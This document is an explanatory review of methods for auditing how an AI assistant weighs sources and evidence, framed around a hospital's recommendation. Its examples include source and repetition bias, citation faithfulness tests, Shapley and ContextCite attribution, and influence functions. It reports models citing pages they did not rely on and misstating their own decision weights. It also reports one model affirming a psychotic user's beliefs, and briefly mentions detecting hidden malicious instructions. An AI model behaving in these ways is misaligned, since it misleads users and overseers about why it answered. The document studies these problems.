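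Models were more accurate when the reviewers had assigned higher certainty to the evidence, even when the prompt told models to grade each study's design. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. That may be right, but reviewers are also more likely to call an effect uncertain when the evidence is poor, and the models tended to avoid that answer whatever the question. The models' accuracy could therefore fall on weak evidence even if they detected its weakness.

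DeepSeek V3 was also right 92.45% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41.21% when none did. But DeepSeek V3 itself judged whether each study agreed, so its reading errors affect both sides of the comparison.

Models may also fail to recognise weak evidence from a short description. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale, and their grades were no better than chance. The task was extremely hard, though, because the models saw only a short statement of each claim, while about 96% of the claims came from a single database of trial reports and had grades based on each trial's risk of bias. The result therefore doesn't show that the models would ignore a full description of how a trial was run.

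Retractions are a clearer case, because a retracted study should usually count for little or nothing. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Without internet access, the models labelled the articles as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. They made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 valid articles. A model can't discount a study because of a retraction it doesn't know about, but these results don't show whether it would do so once told.

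None of these medical studies keeps the finding the same and changes only the study design or the retraction notice, but the hospital could do this with its own cases. It could describe the same result as coming from a randomised trial or from a report on a few patients, then present the trial with and without a retraction notice. It should also check, in separate requests, that the assistant recognises the design and has noticed the retraction. If the assistant does both but still recommends B just as often, more information about the study is unlikely to help, and the hospital could try a weighting rule or remove retracted studies before the assistant sees them.

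## Measuring the influence of the named source

An investigator can also use matched pairs to test the influence of a named source, by changing only the line that says where a claim came from.

### The label-swap test

Suppose two documents in the hospital's prompt disagree about how long patients take to recover after treatment B. One gives six weeks and the other gives ten. When neither names a source, the assistant answers "six weeks" with probability 0.55. When the prompt credits six weeks to the health ministry and ten weeks to a forum user, the probability rises to 0.80. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, a paper from the language-processing conference ACL 2026, measure this change as

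SP = P(A | A from source x, B from source y) − P(A | no sources named),

which here is 0.80 − 0.55, or 25 percentage points.

The investigator then swaps the labels. If the probability of "six weeks" falls to 0.35, the swap has lowered it by 45 percentage points. Comparing the two labelled versions cancels out any preference for six weeks that comes from the claim itself, and running every version in both document orders cancels out any effect of position. The 45-point change could still reflect trust in the ministry, distrust of the forum or both. Pairing each source with an unattributed document helps to separate the two.

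### Why researchers invent sources

If a model favors a claim from the *New York Times* over one from a Reddit user, it could be favoring newspapers in general or relying on what it learned about the *Times* in training. Schuster and colleagues therefore made up their sources. They combined common newspaper titles with fictional places, named government agencies after the same places, generated usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505, and paired common American first names and surnames. They also used 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and products, so no model could have learned in training which fact was right.

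An invented newspaper has no record of being right or wrong, so the test can't show whether a preference for it is deserved. The test also leaves out the effect of expertise. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although newspapers usually rank above individuals. A hospital that wants to know how its assistant treats its own ministry has to use that ministry's name in the test.

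### Governments first, social media last

The study covered 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers gave each model two conflicting facts in tables and had it choose A or B without reasoning first. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly.

Every model favoured a fact with a named source over one without. When both facts had sources, the models overall preferred government, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and no model's preferences formed a cycle. The models' rankings had an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings.

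Differences between sources of the same type mattered less, except that all the models favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. Most models slightly preferred local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people.

Adding "Can't be answered" as an option made little difference. Most models seldom chose it, although nothing in the prompt settled the conflict, and 11 of the 13 produced the same order of sources as before. Asking models which source was more credible was less reliable than the swap. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference had the same direction as the preference in the model's choices but was stronger. In 38, it was significantly reversed.

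### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then gave the weaker source more space. A government agency supported one fact, and social media users supported the other in one of three ways:

| How the prompt presents the social media claim | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
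| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Showing the table twice made all the models favour the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same user. When two users were named above a single table, the models still favoured the government's claim. They were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people making the claim. Telling them to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order of preference.

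Retraining worked better. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and trained a copy to answer prompts with repetition as the original had answered the same prompts without it. The training minimised

L = 0.2 · D(original, copy without repetition) + 0.8 · D(original, copy with repetition),

where D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those the original gave without repetition. The first term preserves the old source preferences, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes. Training used only newspapers and individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users.

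When a government source was compared with no source, retraining the model and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, or 72.5% of its original size. When the government source was compared with social media, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. On those averages, one repetition would turn the original model's preference for the government into a 30-point preference for social media, while the retrained model would still favour the government by about 2 points. Nobody has shown that the method works on larger models or on ordinary documents.

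### Real newspapers, journals and shops

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested twelve models using real source names. The models received pairs of news stories or research papers with the same meaning, or pairs of comparable product listings, with only the outlet, journal or shop varied. Larger models had stronger preferences among sources, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with one another.

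Some of these preferences depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name appeared on medical papers and 19% of the time on computer vision papers. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Others are harder to justify. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. Models also treated a source's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date.

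*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects when twelve mostly newer models ran their own web searches. The researchers first worked out which sites each model favoured, then swapped the site names on pairs of results that met the same requirements. A product was 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to be chosen under a favoured name, depending on the model. The effect was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 2 to 24 points for hotels, where it was not always statistically significant.

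### Left-leaning news selection

Earlier research found that language models tend to recommend left-leaning news. Khan and colleagues tested whether the articles or the outlets were responsible, using 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents left, centre and right coverage side by side. A model read one article of each kind and picked one. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version, showed them in another, and swapped them between articles in others.

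Showing models the outlets' names substantially changed which articles they selected. Models still tended to select an article from a right-leaning outlet when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Most models, though not the smallest, favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, as they had in the controlled tests. Telling a model not to favour any source did little to reduce the skew and sometimes strengthened it.

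The abstract of *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* attributes the skew to trust in certain sources "rather than the content itself". The body of the paper says more cautiously that source preferences further enhance a skew against right-leaning perspectives, which is compatible with the articles contributing too. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, also warn that particular outlets may shape what people see through AI search engines.

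Instructions sometimes help. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price raised its selection of the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. Telling a model what to look for may work better than telling it what to ignore, although the sellers were also little known, so their reputations had less influence to overcome.

### Authors and citations

Models increasingly grade text, and naming an author can change the grade. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated each statement under ten conditions, with the statement attributed to no author or to various human and AI authors, for 192,000 ratings in total.

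When no author was given, agreement was generally above 90%. In their preprint, Germani and Spitale found that all four models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". The largest drop was for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason for the 0% was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, however, the same model agreed slightly more with Chinese authors.

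Citations affect AI judges, which are models that decide which of two answers is better. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added invented books, web links and quotations to one answer in each pair. These are the shares of cases in which a judge picked the better answer:

| Judge | No added citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
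|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded citations, while the newer judges penalised them. Across five judges from 2026, median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 31% when the better answer had it. A benchmark that put citations only on worse answers would have made these judges look more accurate.

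Some verdicts change even when the researchers send the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract the share that changes on repetition from the share that changes when a citation is added. For Claude Haiku 5.5, adding a citation to the better answer changed 37% of verdicts, 26 percentage points more than repetition did. The citations were fake and some were implausible, so the model may have been right to penalise them, but finding out would require a test with real citations.

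### When a source is a good reason

A press release on idw, a German science news service, about the *Science Advances* study recommends asking a model the same question with and without a source, and suspecting bias if the result changes. This test works for an author's nationality, which has no bearing on whether an argument holds. But a changed result isn't necessarily a sign of bias when the source is a health ministry giving recovery figures, because the ministry may be right more often than a forum.

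A source's name is a good reason to believe a claim if the source is more accurate on that subject and the reader can't check the claim directly. Its proper effect then depends on how accurate each source is. If the ministry is right with probability a, the forum user with probability b, their errors are independent and exactly one of the two figures is correct, then

odds after = odds before × [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)].

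Suppose the ministry is right 90% of the time and forum users 60%. Their odds of being right are then 9 and 1.5, a ratio of 6. The assistant's starting probability of 0.55 is equivalent to odds of 1.22, and multiplying by 6 gives odds of 7.33, or a probability of 0.88. Its actual answer of 0.80 would therefore give the ministry slightly too little credit. If the two sources were equally accurate, the whole 25-point shift would be bias. The track-record swaps put these accuracy figures in the prompt, but to estimate a real ministry's accuracy, the hospital would have to check a sample of its past claims.

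A preference can also start as a reasonable shortcut and persist where it no longer helps. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop name. One shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. When two products were equally good, the models chose that shop's product about 50% of the time before training and 70% to 75% afterwards. Training with an even split removed most of an existing preference for Amazon.

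### Crossing source with accuracy

To tell trust from bias, an investigator can give each source both correct and incorrect claims. Suppose the hospital does this with claims that its own records can confirm or refute, and counts how often two assistants accept them:

| | Ministry, correct | Ministry, wrong | Forum, correct | Forum, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 95% | 90% | 40% | 35% |
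| Second assistant | 95% | 30% | 85% | 20% |

The ministry's name adds 55 points for the first assistant and 10 for the second when accuracy is held fixed. Being correct adds only 5 points for the first assistant and 65 for the second when the source is held fixed, so the first assistant mostly follows names. If the ministry had always been right and the forum always wrong, the hospital would have seen only the first and last columns, and both assistants would have looked good. The design requires claims that the assistant can check. For other claims, the hospital can only compare the size of the name's effect with the source's record of accuracy.

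Song and colleagues ran a similar test on search results, pairing items so that one met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other. They counted only cases where an agent selected just one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, agents chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median. With the sites reversed, they did so 2% of the time, and with two neutral sites, 19%.

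Part of this preference could come from reasonable guesses about price. When a listing gave no price, some agents justified their choice by noting that the shop usually has low prices. In a follow-up with equally suitable products, the researchers added the same acceptable price to both listings. Tulu-3-8B then chose the favoured shop 59.3% of the time, down from 87.6%, so much of its preference may have come from guessing the price. Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%, so missing prices explain very little of its preference.

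The same crossed design works for documents and users. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and mathematics. The prompt could include a right or wrong answer from a user, a document, both or neither. A logistic regression estimated how much a correct assertion from each source multiplied the odds of a correct response. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, the estimated multipliers on the common-sense questions were 11.4 for a user and 22.5 for a document.

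Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, or 72.2%. Post-training seems to strengthen this preference. The average ratio of user to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85 for the Llama models, so they switched from favouring users to favouring documents. The preference nearly disappeared when the assertions fitted the context of the question instead of just stating an answer.

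That ratio uses only correct assertions, so it doesn't measure whether a model resists wrong ones. Li and colleagues measured this separately. When a model had first answered incorrectly, it adopted a correct assertion 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and question set. When it had first answered correctly, it resisted a wrong assertion only 31% to 41% of the time. Models were more likely to accept correct assertions from documents than from users, but they were also worse at resisting wrong ones from documents. The models were from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, so current ones may be better at telling correct assertions from wrong ones.

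Compared with ordinary training on the same kinds of question, training on every combination of right and wrong sources raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 21.4% to 51.7% when the assertions were wrong, but lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6% when they were right. If a hospital's assistant showed the same trade-off, this training would improve its overall accuracy only if more than about 19% of the assertions it received were wrong.

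## Tracing one answer to the documents behind it

The patient who asked about Tuesday's recommendation wants to know which documents led to that one answer, not how the assistant treats trials or ministries in general. If the hospital kept the exact prompt, it can remove some of the documents from it, rerun the assistant and see what changes. It can't do this for documents the model learned from in training, because removing one would mean training the model again.

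### Removing one document at a time

Suppose the hospital runs the assistant many times with every combination of the guideline (G), the trial (T) and the letters (L). These are the probabilities that it recommends B:

| None | G | T | L | G, T | G, L | T, L | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The simplest test compares the full prompt with the three prompts that each lack one document. Removing the trial lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.30, so the trial scores +0.40. Removing the letters lowers it to 0.60, so they score +0.10. Removing the guideline raises it to 0.80, so the guideline scores −0.10.

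These scores add up to 0.40, but the three documents together raised the probability of B by only 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70. The totals differ because a document's effect depends on what else is in the prompt. The guideline lowers the probability by 0.30 on its own but by only 0.10 when the trial and the letters are also present, and the removal test measures only the 0.10.

Duplicates cause a worse error. If the prompt contained two copies of the trial and the second added nothing to the effect of the first, removing either copy alone would not change the probability. Each copy would therefore score zero, even though removing both would lower the probability by 40 points.

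### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a document's effect over every order in which someone could add the documents to the prompt. Three documents have six possible orders. The trial comes first in two of them and adds 0.30 each time. In one order it follows only the guideline and adds 0.40, and in another it follows only the letters and adds 0.20. It comes last in the remaining two and adds 0.40 each time. The average is

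(2 × 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 2 × 0.40) / 6 = 0.33.

For n documents, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of documents that leaves out document i, |S| is the number of documents in the set, and v is the probability of B. The guideline gets −0.22 and the letters get +0.08. Before rounding, the three values add up to exactly 0.20.

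As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total change, documents with identical effects get equal shares, a document that never changes anything gets zero, and when two outcome measures are added together, each document's share is the sum of its shares for the two measures. With two copies of the trial, each copy would get 0.16 instead of zero.

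If the trial turns out to be fraudulent, the hospital will want to know what the assistant would have recommended without it, so it needs the removal score. Shapley values suit problems where several parties must share one total. *MaxShapley* (2025), for example, proposes using them to credit the publishers whose pages an AI search engine uses. But the trial's Shapley value of 0.33 averages its effect across several prompts, including some the hospital would never use, such as one that contains only the letters, so it doesn't measure the effect of any single change the hospital could make.

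### Cheaper estimates

Computing exact Shapley values for n documents takes about 2ⁿ model runs, according to *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026). That is 8 runs for three documents and over a million for 20. A common shortcut samples only some of the orders in which documents can be added. *Shapley Context Pruning* uses 50 orders for about ten passages, which takes at most around 500 evaluations instead of 1,024. Another shortcut, KernelSHAP, estimates the same values by regression.

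Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a cheaper method for long prompts, in which each sentence can count as a separate source:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences, keeping each one with probability one half.
2. Calculate how likely the model is to produce its original answer from what remains, and convert this probability to log-odds.
3. Repeat with other random selections.
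4. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up one score for each sentence that remains.

The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large scores and sets many small ones to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Testing the sentences one at a time would take 98 runs.

For the hospital's three documents, fitting the formula to all eight combinations without a penalty gives scores of 1.46 for the trial, −1.04 for the guideline and 0.35 for the letters. With a penalty, the letters' score would be the first to reach zero. The formula predicts a probability of 0.66 for the full prompt, compared with the actual 0.70. The prediction is off because the formula adds the scores without accounting for how documents change one another's effects.

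Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted the effects of new removals. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including removing one source at a time. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite has to repeat its removals for every answer. Its successor, AT2, avoids this by using attention weights, which control how much each attention head, a component of the network, draws on each earlier token. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that averaging these weights works for some models but not others. AT2 therefore first learns from random removals which heads to rely on, and then performs about as well as ContextCite does with many removals.

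| Method | Runs to trace one answer | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Removal one at a time | One per document | Repeated runs |
| Exact Shapley values | About 2ⁿ for n documents | Repeated runs |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Token probabilities |
| AT2 | Less than one, after about 64,000 for training | Attention weights |

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (November 2026) proved that an algorithm can estimate all the one-at-a-time removal scores in a number of runs that doesn't depend on the prompt's length. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of runs. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly when an investigator gradually fades out parts of the prompt. Experiments in the paper support this assumption for a model with about a billion parameters, but nobody has checked it for the largest models.

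Some reported accuracy figures measure how well a method finds the passages people marked as relevant, not the passages that drove the model's answer. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose among fixed options without writing any text first. Its method adds 2% to 7% to the time a decision takes. Removing passages one at a time is 33 to 36 times slower, and ContextCite with 128 removals is 68 to 88 times slower. Jevidence also found the marked passages more accurately than either. But those passages are evidence for the right answer, and Jevidence can find them even when the model answers wrongly. They can help a doctor check a recommendation, but they don't explain why the assistant got it wrong. MaxShapley matches KernelSHAP's agreement with human annotations at less than 7% of the cost, but it never reruns the model without a source, so this agreement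 doesn't show which sources drove the answer either.

Even an accurate removal score is easy to misread, since a document may score close to zero either because it is irrelevant or because the model had already learned its contents in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, applied ContextCite and three similar methods to models before and after training them on relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of this change is correct, because a document has less influence on the answer when the model has already learned what it contains, although Trinh and colleagues treat the change as a failure of the methods. Deleting such a document would be a mistake, since it may be the only evidence a reader can check.

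### Whether the cited pages changed the answer

Many AI systems cite the pages they retrieve, but tracing is still needed because a model may not have relied on the pages it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that page. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

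*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited, then ran the prompt again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

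Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the model never cited those passages for those claims. The earlier study lacked this comparison, which was essential in another version of the test. In that version, the researchers added the words to passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model had cited all of these passages before the change and cited 79% to 90% of them after it, so the high rates are not evidence that the added words attracted citations.

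Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more.

A citation that moves after four copied words is unreliable, but the original page may still have produced the answer. To test this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. The model was using the passages if it gave the false value, and what it had learned in training if it gave the original.

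Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from training, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate also rose from 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off, perhaps because the model had more reason to reject an absurd date. An early version of the test left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

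In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims that came from training still had a citation. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim identified these claims no better than chance. Methods that remove passages did little better. Removing passages one at a time had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested. Putting a false date in a passage forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory, but deleting the passage doesn't. The hospital could run the same test by changing a recovery time in the text of the trial and checking whether the assistant repeats the new figure.

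Counting citations is also a poor way to measure how much each page contributed. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists. GPT-5.4 cited the structured version 0.50 more times per answer on average, without citing more overall. When the researchers generated the answer again, whether the model cited a page at all changed in 15% of cases.

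Commercial AI search also draws on both retrieval and training. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked ChatGPT about home internet and business software through its API. Every page it cited came from its own search, but 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page, which suggests that many of those brands came from its training.

### Influence functions

To find the effect of one training document directly, a developer would have to train the model again without it and compare the two models' answers. For a large model, repeating this for every document would be impossibly expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

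1. Choose a measure f of the output, such as the log-probability of Tuesday's recommendation.
2. Calculate how f would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇f.
3. Calculate the gradient of the model's error on one training example z, written ∇L(z).
4. Estimate how the parameters would have settled without z. This requires the Hessian, H, a table of how the slopes of the average training error change as the parameters move.
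5. Combine the results.

With N training examples, the estimated effect of including z is

influence(z) ≈ −(1/N) · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive result means that the example made the output more likely.

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how the approximation works. It learns the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 by minimising half the squared error, and its trained value is 5. For the number 8, the gradient of the error is 5 − 8 = −3, and both H and ∇f are 1. The estimated influence of the 8 on θ is therefore 3/4. The true influence is 1, because removing the 8 lowers the average from 5 to 4. With more numbers, the relative error would shrink.

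Influence functions are much harder to apply to language models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore simplify it, compress the gradients, or score only training examples that already look relevant. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss and that removing one example moves that point only slightly. Large networks have many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them, so the estimate can differ greatly from the result of retraining. Liaw and colleagues cite accuracy guarantees for influence functions only in convex problems, where any low point is the lowest.

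Duplicates are a problem here too. If thousands of web pages recommend treatment B, each page may have almost no influence on the answer, even if together they explain it. Removing whole groups of documents is a better test, but the approximation becomes less reliable as the group gets larger.

### Matching the text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. It works with the institute's Olmo models because their training data is public. The search takes seconds even though the data contains trillions of tokens.

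A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the answer would have been different without it. The same phrase may appear in thousands of other training documents. The model may also have learned the fact from pages that worded it differently, which an exact search won't find. If the hospital's assistant ran on an Olmo model and repeated a sentence from an old guideline, OLMoTrace could identify where the wording might have come from, but the preference for B could still have a different origin.

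### How Olmo's values changed in training

Because Olmo is open, researchers can also study which stage of training gave a model its values. One team compared five versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from the base model to the finished assistant. Each version answered the 43,960 queries that Zhang and colleagues had selected because twelve other models disagreed on them. The team then used a Bradley-Terry model to rank 265 groups of values for each version.

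The ranking changed most at two stages. Training on example answers from an assistant made Olmo more cautious. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers, made Olmo less cautious again. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little, possibly because it rewarded only answers that software could check.

Some of these changes may reflect refusals more than values. For many of the more protective values, a refusal earned the top grade, so a model that refused more often would score higher on all of them. The researchers wrote new queries that didn't invite refusals, but the protective values still tended to rise and fall together.

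They also tried to predict the changes from the training data alone. They estimated the direction in which each training example would push the model, then compared the average direction with each value. The predictions were generally better than chance, but knowing only how closely each value was linked to refusals often explained the changes about as well. The researchers called their results somewhat inconclusive. One dataset shows why prediction is hard. Its preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what Olmo already wrote, so training on them made the model less safe.

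Tracing a single response had similar limits. After DPO, Olmo began to affirm the beliefs of a user who seemed to be experiencing psychosis. A method that scores training examples using the network's internal activity ranked an example that favoured compliance as the most influential. But the lowest-ranked example favoured refusal, and the scores didn't show why such examples had failed to prevent the behaviour. A ranking always puts some example first, even if the behaviour has no single cause.

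Changing the training data gave clearer evidence. When the researchers trained Olmo on only the more cautious half of a set of conversations, it became more cautious than it did after training on the whole set.

### Training a chosen value into a model

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tested the link between data and values by choosing the value in advance. They had a language model label the values in existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then built a training set for each of 15 values, such as honesty, empathy and creativity. In each set, the answer that expressed the chosen value was always the preferred one. They used DPO to train eight open models on each set, and also tried simply instructing the models to express the value. These are the average shares of answers that expressed the chosen value for three of the models:

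| Model | Unchanged | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

Training alone had little effect on models that had already learned to act as assistants, but an instruction had a large effect. Someone who finds a value in an assistant's answers should therefore check the operator's instructions before searching the training data.

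The labels are also imperfect. Human reviewers confirmed the chosen value in about 77% of the examples they checked, but in only 38% of the empathy examples, possibly because people expect some empathy from any assistant and don't notice it.

Training a model to express one value also changed others. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness. Training for any of the 15 values made models more likely to validate users' feelings. Training for empathy, honesty or legality made them refuse more harmful requests, while training for creativity made them refuse fewer, even fewer than training for deception or violence did. Arora and colleagues measured these side effects with the instruction still in the prompt, so training alone may have weaker ones. Even so, a developer looking for the cause of a harmful answer could easily miss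 it by searching only the training examples labelled "deception" or "violence".

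## Asking the model how much weight it gave each factor

The hospital could also ask its assistant how much weight it gave to the trial, patient safety or cost, then compare the answer with the assistant's choices.

### Four ways to ask

| Format | Question for the hospital's assistant | When the answer is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Top factor | Which single factor mattered most in this recommendation? | That factor contributed most to this choice |
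| Scores | How decisive is each difference between these options, from 0 to 1? | The scores match each factor's contribution to this choice |
| Signed weights | How heavily do you weigh each factor, from −100 to 100? | The reports match the fitted weights |
| Removal | Would your recommendation change without the trial? | A rerun without the trial gives the predicted result |

Signed weights describe a general tendency, while the other three formats describe a single case. In the logistic choice model, a factor contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the options, so safety could have the largest weight and still contribute nothing to a choice between two equally safe treatments. AI models sometimes confuse a factor's weight with its contribution to a particular choice. When Freedman and Toni asked for scores, models in three of the eight settings gave positive scores to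 about 88% of the attributes on which the options were equal.

Investigators should ask for the weights in a fresh conversation, because a model that can see fifty of its own recommendations can work out its weights from them, as any reader could. Plunkett and colleagues therefore show the model a new decision, ask only for the weights, and tell it not to report its choice. They average ten reports, each from a separate conversation. Models that reason before answering can still make the choice in their chain of thought and then describe it, so an investigator who wants to rule that out has to turn reasoning off.

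### Testing reports against random weights

An assistant that claims to weigh safety more heavily than parking may be right only because nearly everyone does. Plunkett and colleagues ruled out such guesses by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini random preferences:

1. They created 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height.
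2. They drew each character's five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.
3. They trained the models on 50 choices per character without ever showing them the weights.
4. They had the models make new choices and estimated the fitted weights by logistic regression.
5. They asked for the weights in separate conversations and compared the reports with the fitted weights.

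The models learned the preferences well: the fitted weights had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the random ones. These are the correlations between reported and fitted weights:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
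| Native preferences, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that common sense was almost no help in guessing the weights. The second shows that the models could report them after learning only from examples of choices. The reports were still rough. If both sets of weights follow bell curves centred on zero, a report has the right sign about 68% of the time at a correlation of 0.54 and about 77% at 0.75.

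To improve the reports, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct answers for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They used the original random weights as the correct answers because the fitted weights still contained traces of common sense, and a model could have improved by learning to report only those traces.

The last two rows concern 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. This is closer to the hospital's situation, but because the weights were no longer random, a model that knows what most people want in a home could make typical choices and report typical weights without knowing anything about its own decisions. The improvement after training is harder to explain this way, although it may partly come from the models learning how to use the scale.

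### When the named factor isn't the deciding one

Freedman and Toni tested two ways of asking, using the drug, policy and software choices described earlier. Models named their top factor in the same reply as the choice, and scored all four factors in a new conversation. The fitted formula had predicted 80.4% of choices, but its top factor matched the one the model named in only 61.0% of cases and the one the model scored highest in 61.3%. Two alternative formulas picked the same top factor as the first in at least 92% of cases, so the choice of formula explains little of the mismatch.

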